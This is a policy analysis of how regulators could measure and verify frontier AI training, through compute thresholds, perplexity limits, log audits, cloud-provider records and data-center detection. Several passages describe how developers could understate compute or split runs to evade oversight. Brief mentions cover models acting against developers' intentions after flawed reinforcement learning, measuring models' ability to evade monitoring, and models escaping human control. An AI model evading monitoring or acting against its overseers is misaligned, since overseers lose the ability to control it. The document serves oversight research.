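A notice requirement alone does not delay a training run. Some proposals would go further by requiring permission for large runs or banning them for a time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that delaying runs is much less effective if research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better training methods during the delay and the developer uses them all at once when the regulator approves a run.

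If efficiency doubles every eight months, a developer that waits a year can train on the same chips as if it had nearly three times as many. Capabilities could then jump, giving testers and regulators less time to react than steady growth would. Lifland adds that the unused methods might leak or be stolen during the delay, and a competitor not bound by the rule could then use them first.

How much progress would build up is uncertain. Some methods may show their value only in large runs, so researchers confined to small experiments might learn more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another reason to expect less. They model the length of task that AI agents can complete, and assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Because task length and compute both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, they derive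 from this model that progress on task length must be proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, slowing the growth of compute would also slow software progress. However, their model assumes that software progress cannot speed itself up without more hardware, and their experimental support is limited.

Their argument does not justify a rule that only delays large runs, though, because such a rule takes no chips away from anyone. A developer waiting for permission could use the idle chips for research experiments and might store up progress faster than before.

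### Cost, test scores and shares of compute

A drafter could base the trigger on money, since cost rises with compute and auditors are used to checking invoices, but the same training run can cost different amounts. The 26 million chip-hours in the Llama example would cost about $53 million at $2 an hour and $105 million at $4, so a $100 million threshold would cover the run only at the higher price. A company that owns its chips has no rental invoice and has some freedom in how it spreads their cost over several projects. As chips get cheaper, a fixed sum also buys more compute each year.

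Test scores are closer to measuring what regulators care about, the model's capabilities. They come too late to trigger a notice before training, but they could trigger duties during the run or before internal deployment. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so a gain of five points may be a larger improvement in one part of the scale than in another. A rule about how fast scores may rise would therefore be hard to interpret. A fixed cutoff suffers less from this problem, since the inspector only has to establish whether a model is above or below it. The developer could still train the model to do well or badly on the test, unless the questions are secret.

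*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes checking how a whole company uses its compute instead of checking a single training run. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, making it hard to hide capabilities work there.

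This approach avoids several problems of the compute threshold. It does not depend on when a run starts or how a company divides its work between pre-training and post-training, and it limits the research that would otherwise build up during a delay. But the limit is a share of a company's compute, so if the company doubles its number of chips, its 5% doubles too. Auditors would also need to know about every chip the company uses, because a hidden data center would make the percentages meaningless. As a first step, Lifland therefore proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company divides its compute that independent auditors would check.

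Lifland and colleagues also propose letting companies use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. An inspector would need to know when training ended, which is again unclear if training is continuous. They developed these ideas in about a week and call them tentative, so the specific numbers deserve little weight.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

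On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and its logarithm is the loss that scaling laws predict.

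Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

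One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that a fixed limit keeps its meaning for longer. When a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, it needs less compute to reach the same perplexity.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total loss of 140. If one splits it into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7. A drafter can solve this by requiring loss to be measured per character. The rule would also have to specify the text, which should be newer than any of the models' training data.

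Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of a limit on loss. The most serious is that pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

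Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise, so an inspector who measured only the loss would pass it.

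The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods, according to the reply as reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The AI Futures Project raised the same objection.

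Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how fast scores on Epoch AI's index rose when the perplexity of the underlying base model stayed the same. Scores rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A limit on perplexity might therefore cut the speed of progress by half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the leading companies' closed models. Those companies would also put more effort into post-training if a limit were in force, so the real reduction could well be smaller.

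Kaplan would keep the loss as a measure and add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would be harder to game than the loss alone, but an inspector would need access to the company's models and staff to check any of them. A low loss doesn't leave the outside traces that a large training run does, so a developer could more easily hide crossing a perplexity limit than crossing a compute threshold. A workable law would probably still use compute to decide who must give notice, then use perplexity and test scores once inspectors have access to the model.

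## Auditing the records of training runs

A developer that reports the compute used in a training run usually holds other records of the run, such as job logs, electricity bills and invoices for rented chips. An auditor can check the reported figure against these records, but this only works if the records exist and the developer has not falsified them all to match the report.

### What developers already have to record

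EU law has the most extensive documentation requirements. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to draw up technical documentation and provide it on request. Under Annex XI, this must include the compute used in training, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and at least an estimate of the energy consumed. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and further information. Erben and colleagues point out that the duty to document also applies below the compute threshold for stricter rules, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP must still keep documentation that the authorities can request.

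The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include an annex on estimating training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers may base the estimate on either the hardware used or the model's design, provided the result is accurate to within 30%, and must keep a record of how they made it. The record may therefore contain only one of the two estimates, and an auditor who wants the other has to ask for it.

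California's SB 53 requires much less information about training. The documents it requires don't have to state how much compute a model used or how long it trained. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, but that version might not mention compute either.

| Record | Source of the duty | When it must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model passes 10^25 FLOP, with evidence | EU AI Act, Article 52 | Within two weeks of the developer knowing, which can be before or during training |
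| Method used to estimate compute | Commission guidelines | In time to support the notice |
| Compute, training time, design, energy | EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | When the model goes on the EU market |
| Safety framework | SB 53 | At all times, for large developers |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Before or at release |
| Job logs, chip monitoring data, rental invoices | No AI law | Whenever the company makes them for its own purposes |

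An auditor most needs the records in the last row. Engineers keep these logs to find faulty chips and crashed jobs, so they will normally exist during a run, but the company can delete them when it no longer needs them. An audit during training would also have little else to examine, because the EU file is not due until release, and only the notice and its evidence are due earlier.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of the cluster's specifications for each phase of training, the measured utilization, the method of estimating compute, the training time, and the model's architecture, including how many weights are active at once. They cite parts of Meta's paper on Llama 3 as a good example, although the paper lacks a specific timeline and full information on the training data. These records would be enough to recalculate the compute, but not to catch a developer that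 had changed the inputs, so a training rule should also require the developer to keep raw logs of the whole run, starting on its first day, until some years after it ends.

### Auditing a declared run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion weights on 11.1 trillion tokens. The developer runs 20,000 chips for 26 days at 45% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. The design and hardware formulas both give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

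The auditor first obtains both counts and every number used to produce them. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, but they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A gap between twofold and tenfold is unusual but doesn't prove non-compliance, so the regulator can ask for a fuller justification of each figure.

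An auditor can also check a run's electricity use and cost. The run takes about 12.5 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 17.5 gigawatt-hours. The auditor can also divide the electricity used by 1.4 kilowatts to get the chip-hours. If the developer rents the chips at $2 an hour, the invoices should come to about $25 million.

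The energy data must be detailed enough to separate the training run from everything else in the building. A yearly total for a data center that also serves customers would be of little use. The source of the figure also matters. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, mentions that developers will need to track compute to derive their energy consumption. An energy figure derived this way will always agree with the compute count, even if the count is false, so the auditor should ask for meter readings or the utility's bill instead.

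The auditor then questions the developer about any gaps, many of which will have an innocent explanation. For example, if a hardware fault forces the developer to restart from a copy of the model saved the day before, the chips repeat a day's work, which the hardware count includes twice and the design count only once.

The auditor tests the explanations by sampling the logs. A training log normally records each step of the run, and multiplying the number of steps by the tokens per step gives the amount of training data. At 16 million tokens a step, this run would have taken about 694,000 steps. After the developer has handed over a complete list of its jobs, the auditor should pick a few days at random and check that the training log, the job scheduler's records and the chips' monitoring data agree for those days.

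Interviews are most useful at this point, because the auditor now knows what to ask. The engineers who prepared the data know roughly how many tokens it contained, and those who ran the cluster know roughly how well it performed. Interviewing them separately makes a false figure harder to defend.

### A run reported at less than half its size

Now suppose the developer reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

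If it falsifies only the hardware count, the design count will still give 2 × 10^25. The two counts would then differ by a factor of 2.2, which is slightly more than honestly reported counts might differ but far less than tenfold. That gap would give the auditor reason to ask questions, but not enough evidence for a finding.

A more careful developer would change one number in each formula, claiming a utilization of 20% instead of 45% and 5 trillion tokens instead of 11.1 trillion. Both counts then come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer reports the true number of chips, number of days and price, so the invoices match. Chips draw less power when they compute less, but not in proportion, and the auditor would need to know how much this cluster draws at each level of utilization to notice the difference. A utilization of 20% is poor but within the usual range, so the developer can say that the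 run went badly.

The Commission's 30% margin helps only in principle. With that margin, a report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP allows for a true figure of up to about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^25, depending on whether the margin applies to the reported or the true amount. This developer is well outside the margin, but the auditor can't establish that without knowing the true figure. Testing the finished model won't establish it either, because an estimate of compute from performance can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

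Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, since the developer supplies all the numbers. The method seems best suited to catching careless mistakes and crude understatement. They consider it highly feasible because the Commission already has the power to request the information it needs. They say the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the numbers directly.

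An auditor who can sample the logs is more likely to detect a false report. A run on 5 trillion tokens should have about 312,500 steps, so a genuine log with 694,000 would expose the false report. To hide this, the developer would have to rewrite the log, the data pipeline records, the dates on saved copies of the model and perhaps the slides on which engineers reported their progress. Falsifying each additional kind of record also tends to involve more employees. An auditor allowed to see only the two totals and their inputs cannot make these comparisons.

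### Accounting for all of a company's compute

An audit like this starts with a run the developer has declared. The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which would instead start from the company's chips and account for everything they do. Lifland would have the auditor check that the company divides its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute elsewhere.

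In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), his colleagues Dean and Larsen describe how such a system could work. The company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips, with each job measured in chip-hours. Each entry would belong to one of four types: research and development, customer use, internal use, and monitoring.

An entry for a research job would name the employee responsible, the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started and to the agent, if any, that started it. AI agents now launch some jobs themselves, so without these links the auditor might find thousands of jobs and no person to ask about them. An entry for customer use would give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training. It would also include the text of the exchange,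 unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep a copy.

The company would then convert its different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment. The main question is whether a job helps make models more capable. Dean and Larsen count any job that does, even if it also improves safety. Chips that are switched off, held as spares or waiting for installation count as idle. In their example disclosure, capabilities research accounts for 64% of the compute, serving customers for 19% and idle chips for 7%.

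They suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would explain how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

A sample of 30 would catch large deceptions quickly and small ones slowly. If 10% of the compute outside capabilities research were really capabilities work, the probability that the sample included at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the share were 2%, the probability would be about 45% for one report and 91% over four reports. This assumes that a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which the company would presumably write carefully.

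The system would make it much harder to leave a training run out of the records. A run using 20,000 chips for 26 days would appear in at least two fortnightly reports, and if the company omitted it, 12.5 million chip-hours would be missing from the total. But the false report in the earlier example would not change the allocation, because the developer lied about utilization and data, not chip-hours. An auditor would still have to examine that run's datasets and logs, so the two kinds of audit work best together.

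Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% despite that motive. The estimate comes from their own analysis of how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond, not from a trial, and no company has yet operated such a system. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail, so the figure is best read as a target for the design.

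Even an error of 6% would be too large for some rules. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research, the cap in one of Larsen and Dean's estimates, might be using 21%. The regulator would still know that the company had cut back sharply from something like 64%. But a 5% limit, like the one Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, would be smaller than the error. The problem is worse for a compute threshold. In a company with 500,000 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips, which at 40% utilization could pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten days.

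### How an audit can fail

All these methods rely on logs that the company's own systems produce. A company can alter a log, switch off logging for part of a cluster, or delete records and claim it was an accident. A partial remedy is for the company to give the auditor a digital fingerprint of its logs every day. The auditor can't read the logs from the fingerprint, but if anyone edits them later, they will no longer match it. The fingerprint can't show that the entries were true when they were recorded. That would take evidence from outside the company's software, such as the electrical current that chips draw, which Kimpson (2026) used to check declared work in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

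Missing logs are a particular problem because they can look like carelessness. A rule can make failure to keep a record a breach in itself and let the authority assume the worst about the gap. For example, if the logs for ten days of a run are missing, the auditor could count those days at the highest utilization the cluster ever reached, so that the developer would gain nothing by losing the logs.

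A developer also learns from regular audits what the auditor looks at. If it reports every two weeks, it will soon notice if the auditor always samples the largest jobs, and it can split a forbidden run into smaller ones. The auditor therefore has to vary the sample and occasionally re-examine old reports.

Even if every log is genuine, an audit can fail because of disputes over which compute counts. The Commission's guidelines count the generation of synthetic data toward training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, but it can still be unclear how much of that generation to include. Developers often have a model write several answers to a question and train only on the best. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 4 × 10^24 on generating ten answers to each question, nine of which it discards. If all the answers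 count, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. If only the answers it used count, the total is 8.4 × 10^24 and it need not. Erben and colleagues cite one public dataset whose makers used 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute, so nobody could audit the total compute spent generating it.

Dean and Larsen also find it hard to separate capabilities research from other work, and admit that they have no crisp definition. They worry, too, that a company could use computers outside its own database. Either problem can arise without anyone intending to lie, as teams gradually learn to describe their work in whatever way fits the limit. They suggest that each report state explicitly that the company has neither mislabeled capabilities research nor used such computers. A false statement would then be easier to punish, especially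 if it appeared in the company's financial disclosures, and executives who could be liable for it would probably check the report more carefully before signing. They would begin with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires.

The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may be reluctant to report problems and risk losing a client. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that claims about the safety of AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. A regulator could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a common fund that companies pay into.

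### The auditors due by the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. In September, they signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House published the dates on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies.

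By the same deadline, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything. None of the dated commitments mentions training compute, so they don't by themselves give an auditor access to job logs or meter readings.

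The auditors may also lack definite claims to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. For example, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for an audit of "model safety" but weaker for an audit of compute, where the claim is a number that the auditor can at least compare with other records.

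The companies could use this by including compute in the contracts they are about to sign. An auditor could start with one recent training run, ask for both counts and the raw logs, and report how far they differ. This first audit would be a modest test of the 6% estimate, although a company that volunteers for an audit has little reason to cheat.

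## Using cloud providers' records to identify large training customers

A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer records who the customer is, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, because it needs this information to send a bill. These records exist whether or not the developer has declared the training run, and the developer can't edit them, so they could lead a regulator to an unreported run.

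### What the provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with six cloud providers to work out what information providers already collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
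| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, data traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Server | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

The provider can use the middle three rows to infer what kind of job a customer is running. A customer that orders tens of thousands of AI chips on one very fast network probably intends to train a large model, because training needs the chips to exchange results constantly. During pre-training, the chips work at a fairly steady rate for weeks, the servers exchange data in a regular pattern, and little traffic goes to the internet. A cluster that serves users constantly receives requests and sends out answers. Power use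 may also help. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could tell training from serving users in simulated power readings.

Reinforcement learning makes training look more like inference because the model generates outputs as it trains, as AlphaGo Zero did in self-play. But those outputs mostly stay inside the cluster, so traffic in and out of the cluster may still show that the job is training.

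Automatic sorting of jobs is promising but not yet good enough to rely on. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs. The researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs vary more. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that sorted 1,000 large jobs would misclassify about 50, and some of those errors would lead it to report an innocent customer to the government. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declarations with the measurements, and following up on doubtful cases.

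A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on the compute used in a training run without knowing what the job is. It uses the same hardware formula as a developer would, but assumes full utilization. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a customer that has used a million chip-hours can't have trained a model with more than 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on those chips. The true figure will be lower, because no run reaches peak speed and the customer may have run several jobs or left chips idle. Many chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so the provider has to use the chip's fastest speed to get a strict limit. The limit covers only the chips this provider supplied.

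### A know-your-customer scheme with an early warning

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to identify its customers. Banks already work under such rules, which help governments trace criminal money. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government introduce one for companies that rent out AI compute, an idea Microsoft had also proposed.

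Heim and colleagues would apply the strict checks only to customers with access to enough chips to train a frontier model. These customers are few enough that the provider can investigate each one and find out who ultimately owns it. Banks do this for risky clients, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports. The effort is worthwhile because identity is the easiest item in the table to fake, and an accurate count of chip-hours is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know who used them.

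A large order for chips could trigger a report by itself. Accumulated use can trigger another, well before the customer reaches a legal threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the provider must warn the regulator once a customer has used enough chip-hours to perform a tenth of that at peak speed, which is about 2.8 million. A customer with 50,000 chips reaches this level in a little over two days. Even at peak speed, the customer would need about 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator has at least three weeks to ask questions. At a more realistic 40% utilization, it has about eight weeks.

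The same warning level would also flag a company that rents 2,000 chips to answer users' questions, after about 58 days. The provider could probably tell from the traffic that the company wasn't training a model. Alternatively, the count could restart every month, which would avoid the false alarm because 2,000 chips supply only about 1.4 million chip-hours a month. A developer could then avoid a warning by staying just under the level each month, but at 40% utilization it would take about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and by then its model would probably be well behind the frontier. If it rented from five providers that didn't share records, however, it could finish in about five months.

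### Detecting a run divided among accounts or providers

Banks and regulators use the term "structuring" for splitting a large transaction into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. RAND, a US research organization, studied the equivalent for AI training with a game-theoretic model, the kind used to study opponents who each anticipate the other's moves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports one of RAND's results, that the developers of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could in theory have hidden its 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP training run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

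At 40% utilization, each of those jobs would take about 7,000 chip-hours and cost about $14,000 at $2 an hour, which is too ordinary to attract attention. But BLOOM used about a seventeenth of the EU threshold, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 10,000 jobs of that size. The example is therefore more worrying for a regulator concerned with small models than for one looking for frontier runs.

In their AAAI conference paper *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) set out a method for finding frontier training runs that developers have split up. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps using code numbers instead of names. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months.

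In this method, the provider first sorts individual jobs. If a customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, it compares the job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, a job above only one or two counts as potential training, and the provider can ignore the rest. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a total compute limit of 10^24 FLOP at this stage, so that the parts of a divided run aren't ignored before they can be added up.

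The second step adds up the computation in each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines consecutive jobs, in case each continues training the same model, and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. The customer goes on a list for inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed could train a frontier model within three to four years. The speed test catches a developer early, before the total grows large.

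Seferis and Fist argue that disguising training won't defeat this method, because a developer can only add activity. It can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like a service for users, but it can't remove the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs. The argument is convincing for ordinary training on one large cluster. But the method adds up each customer's jobs separately, so it can miss a developer that appears in the records as several unrelated customers.

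Seferis and Fist reached their conclusion by reasoning through possible cases and did not run the method on real or simulated provider records, so nobody knows its error rate. The speed test looks likely to produce many false alarms. Training with 10^26 FLOP in three years requires an average of about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,600 chips at 40% utilization. A customer with more chips than that would be flagged for inspection even if it only served users. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because, they argue, few companies can finance frontier training. But more companies can afford 2,600 chips, which cost about $46 million a year at $2 per chip per hour.

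They point out that the method fails when separate clusters can train parts of a model with almost no communication. Experiments have cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, but only with models of up to a billion weights and 32 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. It warns that if this approach keeps scaling, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

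For now, the traffic from a frontier run would still be conspicuous. The 300-billion-weight model in the earlier audit example takes up 600 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If each site sent a full update every 500 steps, each would send more than 800 terabytes over the run, in regular bursts. A training job normally has little reason to send anything outside its own cluster, so a provider that watched for such bursts should notice them. However, providers would have to share what they see to link the sending and receiving sites.

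### The US attempt to require customer checks

The United States first took up these checks to counter hacking. In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who used US cloud services to train large AI models. It also told companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips in the examples here. US developers had to report their own large training runs, but the order gave cloud providers no role in checking those reports.

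In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed rules to carry out both orders. Under *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

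A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated compute, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the security of the weights. In the Department of Commerce's examples, a signed agreement to train such a model was enough to require a report, so the regulator could have learned of a run before it started. An investment in a foreign company also counted if it was made partly in cloud credits and the investor had reason to believe the company would use them for such training.

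The proposal left two important gaps in detection. It set no compute threshold, though the department planned to publish one later, and it made the duty to report depend on what the provider knew. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. But the proposal did not tell providers to add up chip-hours or compare records, so a provider that did neither could plausibly say it had noticed nothing.

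The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Others had told the department earlier that skilled hackers would evade identity checks and that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. The objection about hackers applies less to frontier training, where a customer has to rent tens of thousands of chips and can't easily switch accounts every week.

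President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on the order from 2021. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still described the lack of oversight of cloud computing as a "glaring gap".

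Export controls cover part of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes guidance under which a company may need a license to supply advanced chips or support to a cloud provider if it knows they will be used to train AI models for a customer based in China. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls on chips to their use through the cloud. It had passed the House and was before the Senate in June 2026, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. If it becomes law, providers will need to know their customers well enough to exclude forbidden ones. Neither measure would reveal an undeclared run by an American developer to a regulator.

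### Runs that no independent provider sees

A national rule also reaches only some of the world's providers. Most large AI data centers are outside Europe, so a European regulator that relied on local providers would miss most of these data centers. The American proposal covered US providers and their foreign resellers, but did not treat a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider. Heim and colleagues expect that strict rules in one country would push some customers elsewhere, and that reports about foreign customers would conflict with privacy law. For customers based in allied countries, they suggest that a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the US government.

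Privacy law also limits how much a provider can inspect domestically. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that compelled access to encrypted customer data raises serious problems under the US Constitution. A scheme that uses only billing records and traffic volumes avoids the most intrusive access, but it can't establish what data a model trained on or whether the developer ran a safety test.

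The largest developers are the hardest customers to monitor in this way. Some have close financial ties to their providers, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. A provider that profits from its customer's progress has a reason to overlook a late report or accept a weak explanation. Heim and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and adding outside scrutiny where such ties exist.

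Google and Meta run their own data centers, so for much of their training the provider and the customer are the same company. The law could treat the data center division as a provider and require it to report on the research division, but both answer to the same executives, so the records would lose their main advantage, which is that the developer can't alter them. To check such a company, a regulator needs evidence of its data centers and chips from another source, such as the utility that supplies the power or a registry of chip sales.

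## Finding data centers and keeping track of AI chips

A company that trains models in its own data centers needs land, electricity, cooling and tens of thousands of chips, all of which leave traces outside the company. A regulator can use these traces to work out who could do a large training run, and where.

### Finding a large site

Researchers with no legal powers already find many of the largest sites. Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers covered 86 sites in September 2026 (*AI data centers*). Its *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures them.

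The search for a data center usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, so the researchers look for three features together: rows of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, backup generators along its sides, and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. Free satellite images show when a company clears the land and puts up the roofs, and sharper commercial images show the fans. The researchers sometimes also use thermal images from drones to help tell whether a site is running yet.

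Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. A data center in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute the air. The application often gives the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of each generator. Grid operators also publish some large new connections. A government could go further than Epoch AI by requiring utilities to report every customer that asks for more than, say, 20 megawatts.

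The researchers estimate a site's size mainly from its cooling, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

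Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power (the power for servers, storage and networking, but not cooling) to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

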